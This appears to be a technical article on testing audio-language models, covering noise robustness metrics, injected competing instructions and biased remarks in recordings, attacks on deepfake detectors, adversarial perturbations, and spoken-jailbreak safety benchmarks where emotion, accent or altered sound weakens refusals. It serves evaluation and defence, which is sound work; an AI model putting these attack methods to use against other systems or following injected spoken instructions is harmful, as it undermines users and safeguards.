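Accuracy under manipulation, *A*ₜ, is the basic result. Dividing it by clean accuracy gives the accuracy retained:

$$R_t=\frac{A_t}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The flip rate is the share of answers that change, whether or not they were right:

$$F_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i),q_i)\neq f(x_i,q_i)]$$

Flips come in three kinds. Let *b* be the number of right answers that become wrong, *c* the number of wrong answers that become right, and *w* the number of wrong answers that change to a different wrong answer. Then

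$$A_{\text{clean}}-A_t=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad F_t=\frac{b+c+w}{N}$$

Accuracy hides some of the damage because the answers that noise corrects (*c*) cancel some of those it spoils (*b*). Luo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni on 3,600 MMAU examples with noise at −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the original sound. Only 1,000 MMAU questions have public answers, so the set probably contains several noisy copies of each question. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 59.3%, so the model retained 77% of its score, but about 29% of its answers changed. The two equations therefore imply that noise spoiled between 17% and 23% of all the answers and corrected at most 6%.

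Some answers will flip for reasons unrelated to the content of the noise. Li, Lin and Lee found that even adding silence to a text question changed about a tenth of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's answers. A tester can estimate how often this happens by making a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding a fraction of a second of silence to the end of each clip.

### A model that ignores the audio looks robust

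If noise replaced the recordings, a model that answers from the text alone would keep all of its accuracy. Audio Flamingo 3 kept 91% of its MMAU-Pro score in this test.

The accuracy retained should therefore leave out what the model can do without the recording:

$$R_{\text{audio}}=\frac{A_t-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{none}}}$$

This correction greatly changes the result for Qwen2.5-Omni. On 1,200 of the examples, the model scored as follows:

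| What the model heard | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right clip, with noise at −10 dB | 57.3% |
| Silence | 55.0% |
| A clip from another question | 54.0% |
| An unrelated recording | 52.0% |

The model scored only 2.3 points higher with noisy audio than with silence (95% interval, −0.4 to 5.1). With noise, it kept 77% of its clean-audio accuracy but about 11% of the accuracy that clean recordings added over silence. The clean score used in these comparisons comes from the full set.

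The share depends heavily on the baseline. Foo and colleagues measured 48.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU with no audio file. Using their figure raises the share to about 31%, although the prompts and questions were not identical. Both results suggest that the model lost most of the benefit of hearing the clip, which the 77% figure does not show.

Another approach is to test only the questions that the model answers correctly with audio and incorrectly without it. Accuracy on these questions starts at 100%, but some of the correct answers are lucky guesses, so it will probably fall after any change that disturbs the guesses. Applying the same harmless change used to measure background flips can show how large this effect is.

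### Noise and missing sound

The strength of a change matters because accuracy doesn't always fall steadily. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) added white noise to clips from SAKURA, MMAR and MMAU at five signal-to-noise ratios from 20 to −20 dB. The accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni stayed fairly steady until the noise was as powerful as the clip (0 dB), then fell sharply, so a test that stopped at 10 dB would have missed the drop.

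They also silenced 20% to 100% of each clip in scattered pieces. Both models were stable until more than 60% of the sound was missing. This fits the finding by Foo and colleagues that half a clip often contains enough information to answer the question. Scattered gaps are easier to handle, though, because they leave some sound in every part of the recording.

The type of noise also affects results. *RSA-Bench* (2026), which simulates everyday sound environments, reports that voice-like interference, such as children playing, harms performance considerably more than mechanical noise does. White noise is easy to reproduce, but a model that handles it well may still do poorly in a crowded room.

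Luo and colleagues tested whether training can reduce the damage. A frozen copy of a model receives the clean clip, and a second copy, which is being trained, receives a noisy version. Training moves the second copy's token probabilities towards the frozen copy's and also rewards correct answers. The training set has 14,397 examples from MMAR, with ten types of noise at seven levels from −10 to 30 dB.

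The results for Qwen2.5-Omni were:

| Test | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, clean | 76.6% | 77.6% | +1.0 |
| MMAU, noise at −10 dB | 59.3% | 62.9% | +3.6 |
| New types of noise, −10 dB | 64.8% | 66.8% | +2.0 |
| New types of noise, −5 dB | 67.9% | 68.7% | +0.8 |
| New types of noise, 0 dB | 71.0% | 70.7% | −0.3 |
| Echo, filtering, clipping and other distortions | 75.4% | 74.9% | −0.5 |

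The new noises were a ticking clock, a crackling fire, typing, rain, sea waves and a thunderstorm. The gain on these at −10 dB is only weak evidence that the method generalises, because training corrected 48 answers but made 30 others wrong (McNemar's test, *p* ≈ 0.054). The main test at −10 dB gives much stronger evidence of a gain, with 297 answers corrected and 167 made wrong. It would still be useful to know which 167 these were before deploying the trained model.

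The gain also varied between models. Average accuracy at −10 dB rose by 0.2 points for Step-Audio-2-mini and 0.9 for MiniCPM-o-2.6. Qwen2.5-Omni gained 8.7 points on environmental sounds, more than half of the total improvement across the nine combinations of model and audio type.

The team correctly conclude that the gains do not reliably extend to distortions such as echo and clipping. But those distortions had lowered the untrained model's score by only about one point, so even a perfect remedy could have recovered very little. Stronger distortions would make a better test.

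Removing noise from the recording first often lowered accuracy. On noisy speech, a wavelet filter lowered it by 6 to 9 points for all three models, and a neural denoiser lowered it by 2 to 4. *RSA-Bench* reports the same pattern and attributes it to denoising distorting the meaning. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. A product that includes a denoiser should go through the whole test with the denoiser switched on.

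Luo and colleagues also tested whether noise does more harm when it covers the evidence. They used 470 questions and chose a critical stretch of each clip based on the model's own behaviour. The untrained Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.1% on clean clips, 68.3% with the critical stretch corrupted, and 68.7% with an irrelevant stretch corrupted. Corrupting the whole clip lowered its score to 47.9%. The scores for critical and irrelevant stretches differ by only two questions, so either the method didn't find the evidence or the clips contained the same evidence in several places. Human listeners could settle this by marking the part of each clip they needed to answer the question.

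### Fast speech, elderly speakers and echo

Adding noise with software gives a tester precise control, but it doesn't capture how people change their speech in a noisy place. *VCB Bench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measures how well voice assistants respond to spoken requests in Chinese, therefore uses real speech for most of its tests. Where possible, the same speaker recorded each request again under new conditions, and the original recording served as the control. The team used software to change speed and volume and to create dropouts in the signal.

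The scores are not accuracies. A speech recogniser transcribes the assistant's spoken reply, and GPT-4o rates the transcript from 1 to 5. The published scores fit these ratings multiplied by 20, which makes 20 the lowest possible score. The largest losses came from fast speech, elderly speakers and echo. Each cell below gives the control score followed by the score after the change:

| Model | Fast speech | Elderly speakers | Echo |
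|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 88.3 → 39.1 | 80.4 → 46.3 | 79.0 → 43.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 90.0 → 86.1 | 72.1 → 29.2 | 69.8 → 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 79.1 → 79.1 | 74.2 → 73.8 | 66.0 → 47.8 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 81.7 → 64.8 | 70.8 → 68.3 | 73.3 → 48.5 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 83.0 → 69.1 | 74.6 → 69.2 | 76.0 → 38.0 |
| MiMo-Audio | 91.7 → 50.4 | 87.1 → 83.3 | 85.3 → 57.0 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 92.6 → 45.7 | 84.2 → 68.8 | 84.8 → 60.8 |
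| Qwen3-Omni | 97.0 → 93.9 | 87.9 → 65.0 | 94.3 → 67.3 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 95.2 → 86.1 | 86.3 → 82.9 | 90.5 → 53.3 |

Hu and colleagues write that GLM-4-Voice drops from over 80 to below 40 under these conditions. Their detailed results support this only for fast speech, where its average rating fell from 4.4 to just under 2 out of 5, though the losses for elderly speakers and echo were still severe.

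Echo lowered every model's score, by an average of 28 points. Fast speech and elderly speakers affected some models far more than others. Kimi-Audio lost only 4 points on fast speech but 43 on elderly speakers, while MiMo-Audio lost 41 on fast speech and 4 on elderly speakers. The control scores don't predict these differences. Qwen3-Omni led Qwen2.5-Omni by almost 14 points on the controls for elderly speech, but trailed it by nearly 9 when the speakers were elderly.

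A high average can hide such failures. GPT-4o-Audio scores 80.3 overall for changes in the speaker, but only 46 of the 349 clips in that average have fast speech. Many of the others have regional accents or altered volume, which caused the model few problems.

These sets are small, with 46 clips for fast speech, 48 for elderly speakers and 80 for echo. The result for elderly speakers is also harder to interpret because the younger controls are different people, whose accent, clarity or recording equipment may differ. Recording several clips from each of many older speakers would help separate the effect of age from that of one unusual voice.

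The benchmark also includes changes to what people say, such as grammatical mistakes and sudden changes of topic. Most models' scores fell much less with these changes than with echo. Not all of these changes count as acoustic manipulation, though. In one topic-shift example, the speaker asks for botany textbooks, then decides they would be too dull and asks for illustrated popular science books instead, which changes the right response.

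### A voice that states the wrong answer

An added voice can supply false evidence, whereas noise removes evidence. In the 2025 faithfulness study, Mousavi and colleagues mixed SAKURA clips with a synthetic voice that repeated a wrong answer several times, at a power comparable to or lower than the original sound's. On questions about animal sounds, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 25%. Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly more robust but still lost a lot of accuracy. In the later AnchorPrompt tests, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell similarly across all of SAKURA.

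The right answer has not changed, because the original animal is still in the clip and the question still asks about it. But the study reports no test with human listeners, and a repeated voice could cover a short or quiet animal call, making some questions harder for people too. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, given its size, especially since Audio Flamingo 3 performed well with white noise as powerful as the clip.

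The researchers also made control versions in which the voice states the right answer, which separates two possible causes. If the voice merely distracts the model, accuracy should fall whatever the voice says. If the model repeats what it hears, accuracy should fall when the voice states a wrong answer and rise when it states the right one. Counting how many of the new wrong answers match the option the voice stated also helps.

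To measure how the added voice affected the models' reasoning, a judge model rated how closely each written explanation matched the one for the clean clip, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). For Audio Flamingo 3 on animal sounds, the average rating was 4.25 when the voice gave the right answer and 3.04 when it gave a wrong one. With faint white noise at 20 dB, it was 4.41. What the voice said therefore affected the explanations more than its presence did, although explanations that reach the same conclusion would be more alike anyway.

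The same scale can reveal invented evidence. An explanation that describes sounds should change when there are none, so a low similarity score is better here. When the researchers replaced MMAU clips with silence, Audio Flamingo 3's explanations still scored 3.65 for similarity to those it gave with the real audio. Qwen2.5-Omni more often replied that it couldn't hear anything, and its similarity scores were lower on five of the six sets of questions.

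Mousavi and colleagues then edited the explanations to test whether they influenced the answers. Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning had almost no effect, but cutting it short, adding mistakes or replacing it with meaningless text changed many answers. The models were therefore using their written reasoning. That reasoning was often poorly connected to the recording, however, so a model's explanation is not reliable evidence that it used the audio.

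### Competing instructions and biased remarks

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) tested five models with four kinds of added audio: an unrelated environmental sound, a competing instruction, a biased remark about men or women, and a misleading standard given to a model that is judging recordings. They used a different type of score for each kind of harm.

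For environmental sounds and competing instructions, the defence success rate is the share of attempts that fail to mislead the model. For biased remarks, people rate the replies for harmlessness and consistency, and the context robustness score (CRS) compares the ratings with and without the remark:

$$\text{CRS}=\frac{1}{1+|\bar s_{\text{before}}-\bar s_{\text{after}}|+|\sigma_{\text{before}}-\sigma_{\text{after}}|}$$

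Here *s̄* is the average rating and *σ* measures the spread. A score of 1 means that neither changed. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the spread stays the same, a CRS of 0.5 means that the average has moved from one end of the rating scale to the other, not that half the robustness remains.

The judgement robustness index (JRI) covers models that act as judges:

$$\text{JRI}=1-\frac{|\mu_{\text{after}}-\mu_{\text{before}}|}{\max(|\mu_{\text{good}}-\mu_{\text{before}}|,\,0.01)}\,(1-p)$$

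In this formula, *μ* is the average mark. "Before" and "after" refer to poor recordings without and with the added voice, "good" refers to good recordings, and *p* is the corrected p-value for the change. Suppose a model gives poor recordings a 1 and good recordings a 5, but gives the poor ones a 4 once the voice is added. If *p* is close to 0, the JRI is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

The team also tried system prompts that told the models to ignore interference. These are the results without and with the prompts:

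| Test and measure | GPT-4o-audio | Qwen-omni-turbo | Qwen2-Audio | Salmonn-7B | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sound, defence success | 26% → 28% | 32% → 30% | 10% → 15% | 64% → 68% | 19% → 21% |
| Competing instruction, defence success | 3% → 5% | 92% → 98% | 10% → 32% | 48% → 75% | 94% → 96% |
| Biased remark, CRS | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.43 → 0.62 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
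| Judging emotion, JRI | not given | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.29 → 0.42 |
| Judging audio quality, JRI | 0.33 → 0.46 | 0.04 → 0.25 | 0.31 → 0.42 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.81 → 0.88 |

No model did well throughout. GPT-4o-audio was almost unaffected by biased remarks but followed the competing instruction 97% of the time. Voice assistants normally have to follow spoken instructions, so training them to do so may cause part of this failure. The test is still relevant to any product that processes other people's recordings, because a voice in a recording shouldn't be able to give the product instructions.

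The prompts usually helped a little and sometimes a lot. Salmonn's resistance to competing instructions rose from 48% to 75%, while GPT-4o-audio's rose by only two points and remained very low. A developer who adds such a prompt should also repeat the clean test, because telling a model to ignore background sounds could make it worse at answering questions about them.

Hou and colleagues found that results also depended on the volume, speed and position of the added audio. Louder additions did more harm when models judged audio quality, and speeding up the added audio generally made it less effective. The most effective position varied between models and tests. Anyone reporting a single figure for robustness to injected speech therefore needs to report all three settings with it.

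Some of the published results need checking. The text describes Phi-4-Multimodal as especially robust to environmental sounds, but the table gives it a defence success rate of 19%, compared with 64% for Salmonn. Qwen-omni-turbo's CRS of 0.43 is also below the formula's minimum, which is about 0.45 if ratings run from 0 to 1, as the team describe.

A model that can't tell recordings apart can also get a high JRI. If it rated every recording a 3, it would get the maximum JRI of 1, because the added voice would never change its rating. Salmonn's scores of 0.97 and 0.99 therefore can't establish that it is a good judge, and they need to appear beside its accuracy on unaltered recordings.

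### When the added sound changes the right answer

This kind of test can mark a reasonable answer as a failure. In one example from Hou and colleagues, two people talk briefly about the time and a meeting. Asked where the conversation might be taking place, the model answers "Office". After the researchers add the sound of a flushing toilet, the model answers "Bathroom", which the test counts as a successful attack.

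But a human listener might also say "Bathroom", because the flush is good evidence about the setting and the listener can't know that someone added it later. In another example, the sound of waves changes the answer from "Street" to "Seaside". If many of the test questions resemble these, the low defence success rates for environmental sounds are due more to the questions than to weaknesses in the models.

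Adding a voice can cause the same problem. If the question is how many people are speaking, an extra speaker changes the correct answer, for example from two to three. If the question is what someone in the clip will do next, a new remark may supply relevant information. But a voice saying "cat" over the sound of a dog does not change which animal is making the noise.

Testers can deal with this by asking new listeners to answer the question from the altered clip. If most give the original answer, testers can keep the question. Otherwise, they should drop it or write a new answer for the altered version. Making the question more specific also helps. For example, "What animal can you hear?" is less ambiguous when reworded as "Which animal makes a sound in this clip? Ignore anything a person says about it."

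### Altered audio in deepfake detection

Altering a recording is less likely to change the right answer when the task is to decide whether a voice is real or synthetic, because adding traffic noise to a synthetic voice doesn't make it real. In *SARA*, Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) used this task to test five open models they had trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and fake speech. They added background noise to the recordings and changed the timing, the pitch, the shape of the sound and the acoustic space.

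Each model had one version that gave only a verdict and another that explained its reasoning first. The attack success rate here measures how often the altered audio defeats the detector, not how often a model gives harmful answers.

| Model | Verdict only: clean accuracy | Verdict only: attack success | With reasoning: clean accuracy | With reasoning: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 94.5% | 25.6% | 97.4% | 46.3% |
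| Qwen2-Audio | 99.1% | 36.6% | 97.1% | 45.7% |
| Granite 3.3 | 99.9% | 34.4% | 82.1% | 49.7% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 94.4% | 40.7% | 88.8% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 3n | 99.8% | 30.6% | 77.3% | 49.1% |
| Average | 97.5% | 33.6% | 88.5% | 47.4% |

Even detectors with almost perfect accuracy on unaltered audio failed on about a third of the attacks. Reasoning made every model easier to fool, possibly because a longer reply gives the model more chances to misinterpret an odd sound. These models were trained on synthetic explanations, so models trained on expert explanations might behave differently.

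Accuracy on unaltered audio also needs a baseline for this task. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that only about one recording in ten on the main test is real. A detector that labeled every recording fake would therefore score about 90%, and it would detect every fake voice no matter how much noise the tester added. Reporting results separately for real and fake recordings would show that it got every real one wrong.

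The explanations sometimes showed signs of altered audio that the verdicts did not. Under acoustic attacks, the share of explanations that supported the model's verdict fell by an average of 14.2 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to detect altered audio from the explanations and related scores, without the audio itself. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 77.6%. The score fell to 53.7% when the explanations came from models trained on data from a different generator, so the classifier would need retraining and testing for each new system.

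The correct label is sometimes disputable, even here. A real person's voice is still real after someone changes its pitch, but a forensic examiner could reasonably call the recording manipulated. The model's instructions should define "fake" as either a synthetic voice or any edited recording.

### Small changes computed to mislead a model

In all the tests so far, the tester chose the changes in advance. Adding random noise is a poor substitute for using an algorithm to search for an equally strong change that makes the model answer wrongly.

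Suppose a model's preference for one answer over another depends on a weighted sum of *n* audio samples, and that every weight has the same size, *a*. The tester may raise or lower each sample by *ε*. Random changes mostly cancel out, while a search can choose every change to push in the same direction. The typical effect of random changes and the greatest possible effect are:

$$\Delta_{\text{random}}\approx\sqrt{n}\,a\varepsilon,\qquad \Delta_{\text{worst}}=n\,a\varepsilon$$

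The worst change is therefore √*n* times as effective. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second has 160,000 samples, so the ratio is 400. Random noise would need 400 times the amplitude, or about 52 dB more, to have the same typical effect. Real LALMs are far more complicated than a weighted sum, so the number is only an illustration, but the reasoning explains how a model can cope with loud random noise and still fail after a change that a listener barely notices.

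Even a large number of random tests can miss a rare change that makes the model answer incorrectly. If one in a million of the allowed changes does this, 1,000 random attempts have only a 0.1% chance of finding one. The model would pass almost every set of 1,000 attempts, but its worst-case accuracy on that question would be zero.

The success of a search also depends on how much the searcher knows about the model. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peri and colleagues in which attacks on speech models succeeded 90% of the time with access to the model's internals and 10% without it. An outsider's low success rate may therefore reflect limited access, so it doesn't establish that harmful changes are rare, and it could rise if someone releases the model's weights.

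A search that finds misleading changes to the audio gives firm evidence about worst-case accuracy, provided that listeners confirm the right answer hasn't changed. If a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and the search finds misleading changes for 40 of those 75, its worst-case accuracy is at most 35%. If a better search finds them for ten more, the limit falls to 25%. Because a weak search can miss misleading changes, testers should report the largest change they allowed, what access they had to the model and how many attempts they made per question.

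## Testing safety when the request is spoken

In a safety test, the spoken request is itself harmful, whereas injected speech competes with a harmless question. The model should refuse the harmful request or reply without giving any real help.

### Building the test

1. Choose harmful requests, usually from a published text set. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, merged four such sets and removed overlapping items, which left 246 requests.
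2. Turn each request into speech. Most teams use a synthetic voice, because it is cheap and lets them keep the speaker constant. People should record at least a sample, since synthetic speech lacks the hesitations, room acoustics and microphone faults of a real call.
3. Give the same model the written version. If it refuses the text but answers the recording, its safety training hasn't carried over to speech.
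4. Record the same words with other voices, accents, emotions and speeds, changing one thing at a time.
5. Add harmless requests, including some that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill wasps. These catch over-refusal.
6. Sort the replies by a written rule, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

Aloufi and colleagues sort model replies into four levels: a refusal, a harmless reply, a reply that gives risky information along with warnings, and a plainly harmful reply. They count the last two as successful attacks.

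For *n* harmful and *m* harmless requests, the two basic rates are

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i,\qquad \text{over-refusal rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}r_j$$

where *u* is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful, and *r* is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request. ASR here stands for attack success rate. (In papers on speech it often means automatic speech recognition.)

The attack success rate depends on the judge. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each reply from 1 (safest) to 5, and counted 4 or 5 as a success. When people checked 180 ratings, they agreed almost perfectly with the judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.97). Aloufi and colleagues used gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which matched a human's safety label on only 68% of 50 sampled items. Some of the gap may come from the finer scale Aloufi and colleagues used, because two people could also disagree about whether a polite deflection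 is a refusal or a harmless reply.

Judge errors matter most for models that rarely fail. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 100, even a perfectly safe model will have a measured attack success rate of about 1%.

### Five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Contents | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| AudioTrust | More than 4,420 clips covering safety, fairness, privacy, invented content, robustness and speaker authentication | A broad first check |
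| JALMBench | 246 harmful requests, expanded to 245,355 clips and 11,316 written prompts | Comparing speech with text, and attacks with one another |
| AJailBench | Adversarial spoken prompts, with a toolkit for altering them while keeping their meaning | Checking whether altered sound weakens refusals |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | Openly harmful and indirectly worded requests, in original and edited recordings | Comparing direct requests with veiled ones |
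| Omni-SafetyBench | 23,328 test cases in 24 combinations of input types | Models that take images or video as well as sound |

*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models. Human experts agreed with its automated scoring more than 97% of the time. The closed models resisted harmful requests better than the open ones, but highly emotional speech still affected them. Some open models gave risky advice in multi-turn conversations. The benchmark covers each of its six areas in limited depth, since together they have about as many clips as JALMBench devotes to plain harmful requests in different voices and languages.

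JALMBench covers 12 models. On harmful requests with no attack applied, the average attack success rate was 21.5% for speech and 17.0% for text. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 were less safe with speech, but SpeechGPT and Spirit LM were less safe with text. With 246 requests, the 95% margin of error for a single model at 21.5% is about 5 points, so a gap of 4.5 points, the average here, would be weak evidence of a difference in any one model. Non-US accents tended to raise the success rate. The strongest attack succeeded 96.2% of the time.

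AJailBench, introduced in *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), and *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) focus on altered recordings, so they come closest to testing whether acoustic manipulation weakens safety. In Jailbreak-AudioBench's tests, certain accents noticeably weakened the safety of the SALMONN models.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) presents the same requests in 24 combinations of text, images, video and sound, with 972 cases per combination if the cases are split evenly. Safety fell sharply with the more complex combinations, and for most models failures were most likely when sound was combined with images or video. Good results on spoken requests alone may therefore overstate the safety of an assistant that also has a camera.

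Most of the models in these benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are more useful for designing a test than for judging a current assistant.

### Changing only the speaker's emotion

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, kept the words and the speaker the same and changed only the emotion. A synthetic voice read 520 harmful requests from the text dataset AdvBench. It read each one in a neutral tone and in five emotions (angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad) at low, medium and high intensity. This made 16 versions of each request, or 8,320 clips in total. At least three trained annotators checked every clip, and if they disagreed about the emotion or its intensity, the team remade it.

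The team scored the replies in two ways. A script looked for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" and counted every reply without one as unsafe. GPT-4o separately judged whether each reply followed the request and contained harmful information. In the table, the speech figures are averages over the six emotions, and the last column gives the range across the emotions.

| Model | No refusal phrase, text → speech | Judged harmful, text → speech | Judged harmful, lowest to highest emotion |
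|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0% → 5.0% | 2.3% → 1.8% | 1.2–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9% → 0.5% | 1.0% → 0.2% | 0.1–0.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.7% → 2.9% | 2.9% → 0.7% | 0.4–1.0% |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8% → 87.0% | 23.7% → 28.1% | 21.7–34.2% |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4% → 75.2% | 48.5% → 73.6% | 70.8–81.0% |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.4% → 79.6% | 45.2% → 68.2% | 64.0–71.8% |
| SpeechGPT | 8.9% → 29.6% | 19.0% → 15.1% | 12.8–17.5% |
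| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2% → 10.1% | 1.2% → 4.9% | 3.1–8.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.9% → 4.1% | 2.1% → 2.6% | 1.7–3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9% → 9.9% | 1.4% → 3.4% | 2.8–4.8% |

Switching from text to speech raised the share of SALMONN 7B's replies without a refusal phrase by 67 percentage points, but raised the share judged harmful by less than five. At least 59% of its replies to spoken requests contained no refusal phrase but weren't judged harmful, and many of these were probably irrelevant or confused. Phrase matching can also miss harmful replies. In the text test, the judge labelled 19.0% of SpeechGPT's replies harmful, although only 8.9% lacked a refusal phrase, so at least a tenth of its replies were labelled harmful despite containing one.

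Feng and colleagues conclude that most of the models are less safe with speech than with text. The script's results support this for nine of the ten models, but the judge's results support it for only six. The judge is the better measure because it evaluates the content of the reply.

The speaker's emotion affected how safely some models replied. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful replies to 3.3% of requests spoken in a neutral voice and 8.0% of those spoken in an angry one. The most dangerous emotion varied by model, and SALMONN 7B did worst with a neutral voice. A tester who records only neutral and angry speech would miss several of these weak points.

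The study also reports that medium emotional intensity is often the riskiest. For each model, the team took the non-neutral emotion that produced the most harmful replies and compared its three intensities. Medium intensity produced the most harmful replies in five of the ten models, low in two, and high in two, with a tie in the remaining model. Some of the differences behind the medium results are tiny. DeSTA2.5-Audio gave seven harmful replies out of 520 at medium intensity, compared with six at low intensity.

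The two largest effects contradict the pattern. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful replies to 18, 19 and 88 of the 520 angry requests as the anger increased. For SALMONN 13B, medium disgust was the safest of the three levels. The evidence is too mixed to support a general rule about medium emotion, which is a reason to test every intensity.

Emotion also changed the length of the recordings. Disgusted clips averaged 8.4 seconds and sad ones 7.0, so pace may explain some of the differences. Recording a neutral voice at several speeds would help separate the effect of pace from that of emotion.

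### A model that mishears can look safe

A model that can't make out a request will rarely give a harmful answer to it. Suppose two models hear the same 100 harmful requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood | 95 | 40 |
| Harmful answers | 19 | 12 |
| Attack success rate | 19% | 12% |
| Attack success rate on understood requests | 20% | 30% |

Model B looks safer by attack success rate, the usual measure, but it helps with a larger share of the harmful requests it understands. If its developer improves its speech understanding and changes nothing else, its attack success rate could rise from 12% to around 30%.

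In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues attribute the lower spoken attack success rates of SpeechGPT and Spirit LM to the models' poor performance with audio. This explanation weakens the paper's suggestion that discrete audio tokens preserve a text model's safety better than continuous vectors do. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM are two of only three models in the study known to use discrete tokens, so poor audio performance could account for part of the apparent advantage of discrete tokens.

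There are several ways to check for mishearing:

- In a separate session, ask the model to transcribe the recording, and check whether the transcript keeps the words that make the request harmful.
- Ask what the speaker wants, with one correct option and several plausible wrong ones.
- Play harmless sentences of similar length and vocabulary in the same voice. This helps when a model declines to transcribe or discuss harmful speech.
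- Repeat the check after every change to the sound.

Two models may understand different requests, and the weaker one may understand only the short, simple ones. A tester should therefore compare their safety only on requests that both understood, so that the comparison is fair. The rate of harmful answers over all requests is still worth reporting, because it estimates how often the current product would answer such requests harmfully.

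### Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4 on matched speech and text

Aloufi and colleagues built a comprehension check into their comparison of Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. They took 100 requests from each of 14 harmful categories, used one neutral American voice for all 1,400, and gave the models the written versions too. A judge first decided whether each reply showed that the model had understood. Only those replies counted towards the safety scores:

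| Replies to understood spoken requests | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Harmless without refusing | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Risky or harmful | 9.9% | 11.4% |

The percentages for individual categories imply that Phi-4-Multimodal understood about 96% of the requests and Qwen2-Audio about 91%. If misunderstood requests never led to harmful answers, the attack success rates over all 1,400 requests would be about 9.5% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 10.4% for Qwen2-Audio. The comprehension check therefore widens the gap between the models slightly, to 1.5 points, which is still within the margin of error and small compared with the judge's disagreements with the human checker.

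In this check, the judge is instructed to accept a refusal as evidence of understanding, so a model that replies "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" to a muffled recording would probably pass even if it had not understood the request. A separate transcript or comprehension question would catch such cases.

Aloufi and colleagues treat refusal as the ideal response to every request in the set, which seems too strict for some categories. Phi-4-Multimodal refused only 10% of requests about controversial topics, but 88% of its replies were harmless and 1% were risky or harmful. For a question about politics, a balanced answer may well be better than a refusal. Qwen2-Audio's 21% failure rate on drug-related requests is more worrying.

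Both models were less safe with speech than with text. By one measure, the relative loss of safety was about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and about 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal. The team takes its results as support for the view that a model's design shapes its safety, but comparing these two models can't isolate the effect of design. Both convert speech to continuous vectors, and they also differ in their training data and underlying language models.

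The accent tests compared the severity of the models' replies to the same harmful requests spoken in American, English, Irish, Australian, Indian and African accents. Phi-4-Multimodal's largest differences were between African accents and English or American ones. Qwen2-Audio's differences were larger overall, and were greatest between Indian accents and American or Australian ones. Both models also treated some pairs of emotions differently, such as sad and angry. Both replied to harmless requests in a neutral, professional tone whatever the accent, so a fairness test that used only harmless requests would have missed much of the difference in treatment.

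For the security test, the team made small changes to the recordings using gradients from a separate speech recogniser, wav2vec 2.0. A gradient indicates how changing each audio sample would affect a model's output. The team tried FGSM, which changes the audio in one step, and PGD, which changes it over several steps, and published results for Qwen2-Audio. The model took longer to reply to the altered recordings, and its replies were usually shorter. With both methods, the average similarity in meaning to its original replies was 0.84, and comprehension fell only slightly.

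Aloufi and colleagues describe the model as resilient in comprehension and content. But their measures for this test don't include refusals or harmful answers, so the results don't show whether the changes weakened safety. Similarity isn't enough to show this, because a refusal and a harmful answer about the same subject may share many words. The changes also targeted a different model, and a search aimed at Qwen2-Audio itself might have done much more damage.

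### The number of tries and the cost of an attack

A model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. For that request, the success rate is 10% per try but 100% if the tester counts any success in ten. Over *n* requests with *k* tries each, the two rates are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{try}}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_{ij},\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\le k}u_{ij}$$

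Suppose a tester gives each of two models 100 harmful requests, ten times each:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 requests, once in ten tries each | 4 requests, on every try |
| Harmful replies out of 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Success rate per try | 4% | 4% |
| Success rate if any of ten tries counts | 40% | 4% |

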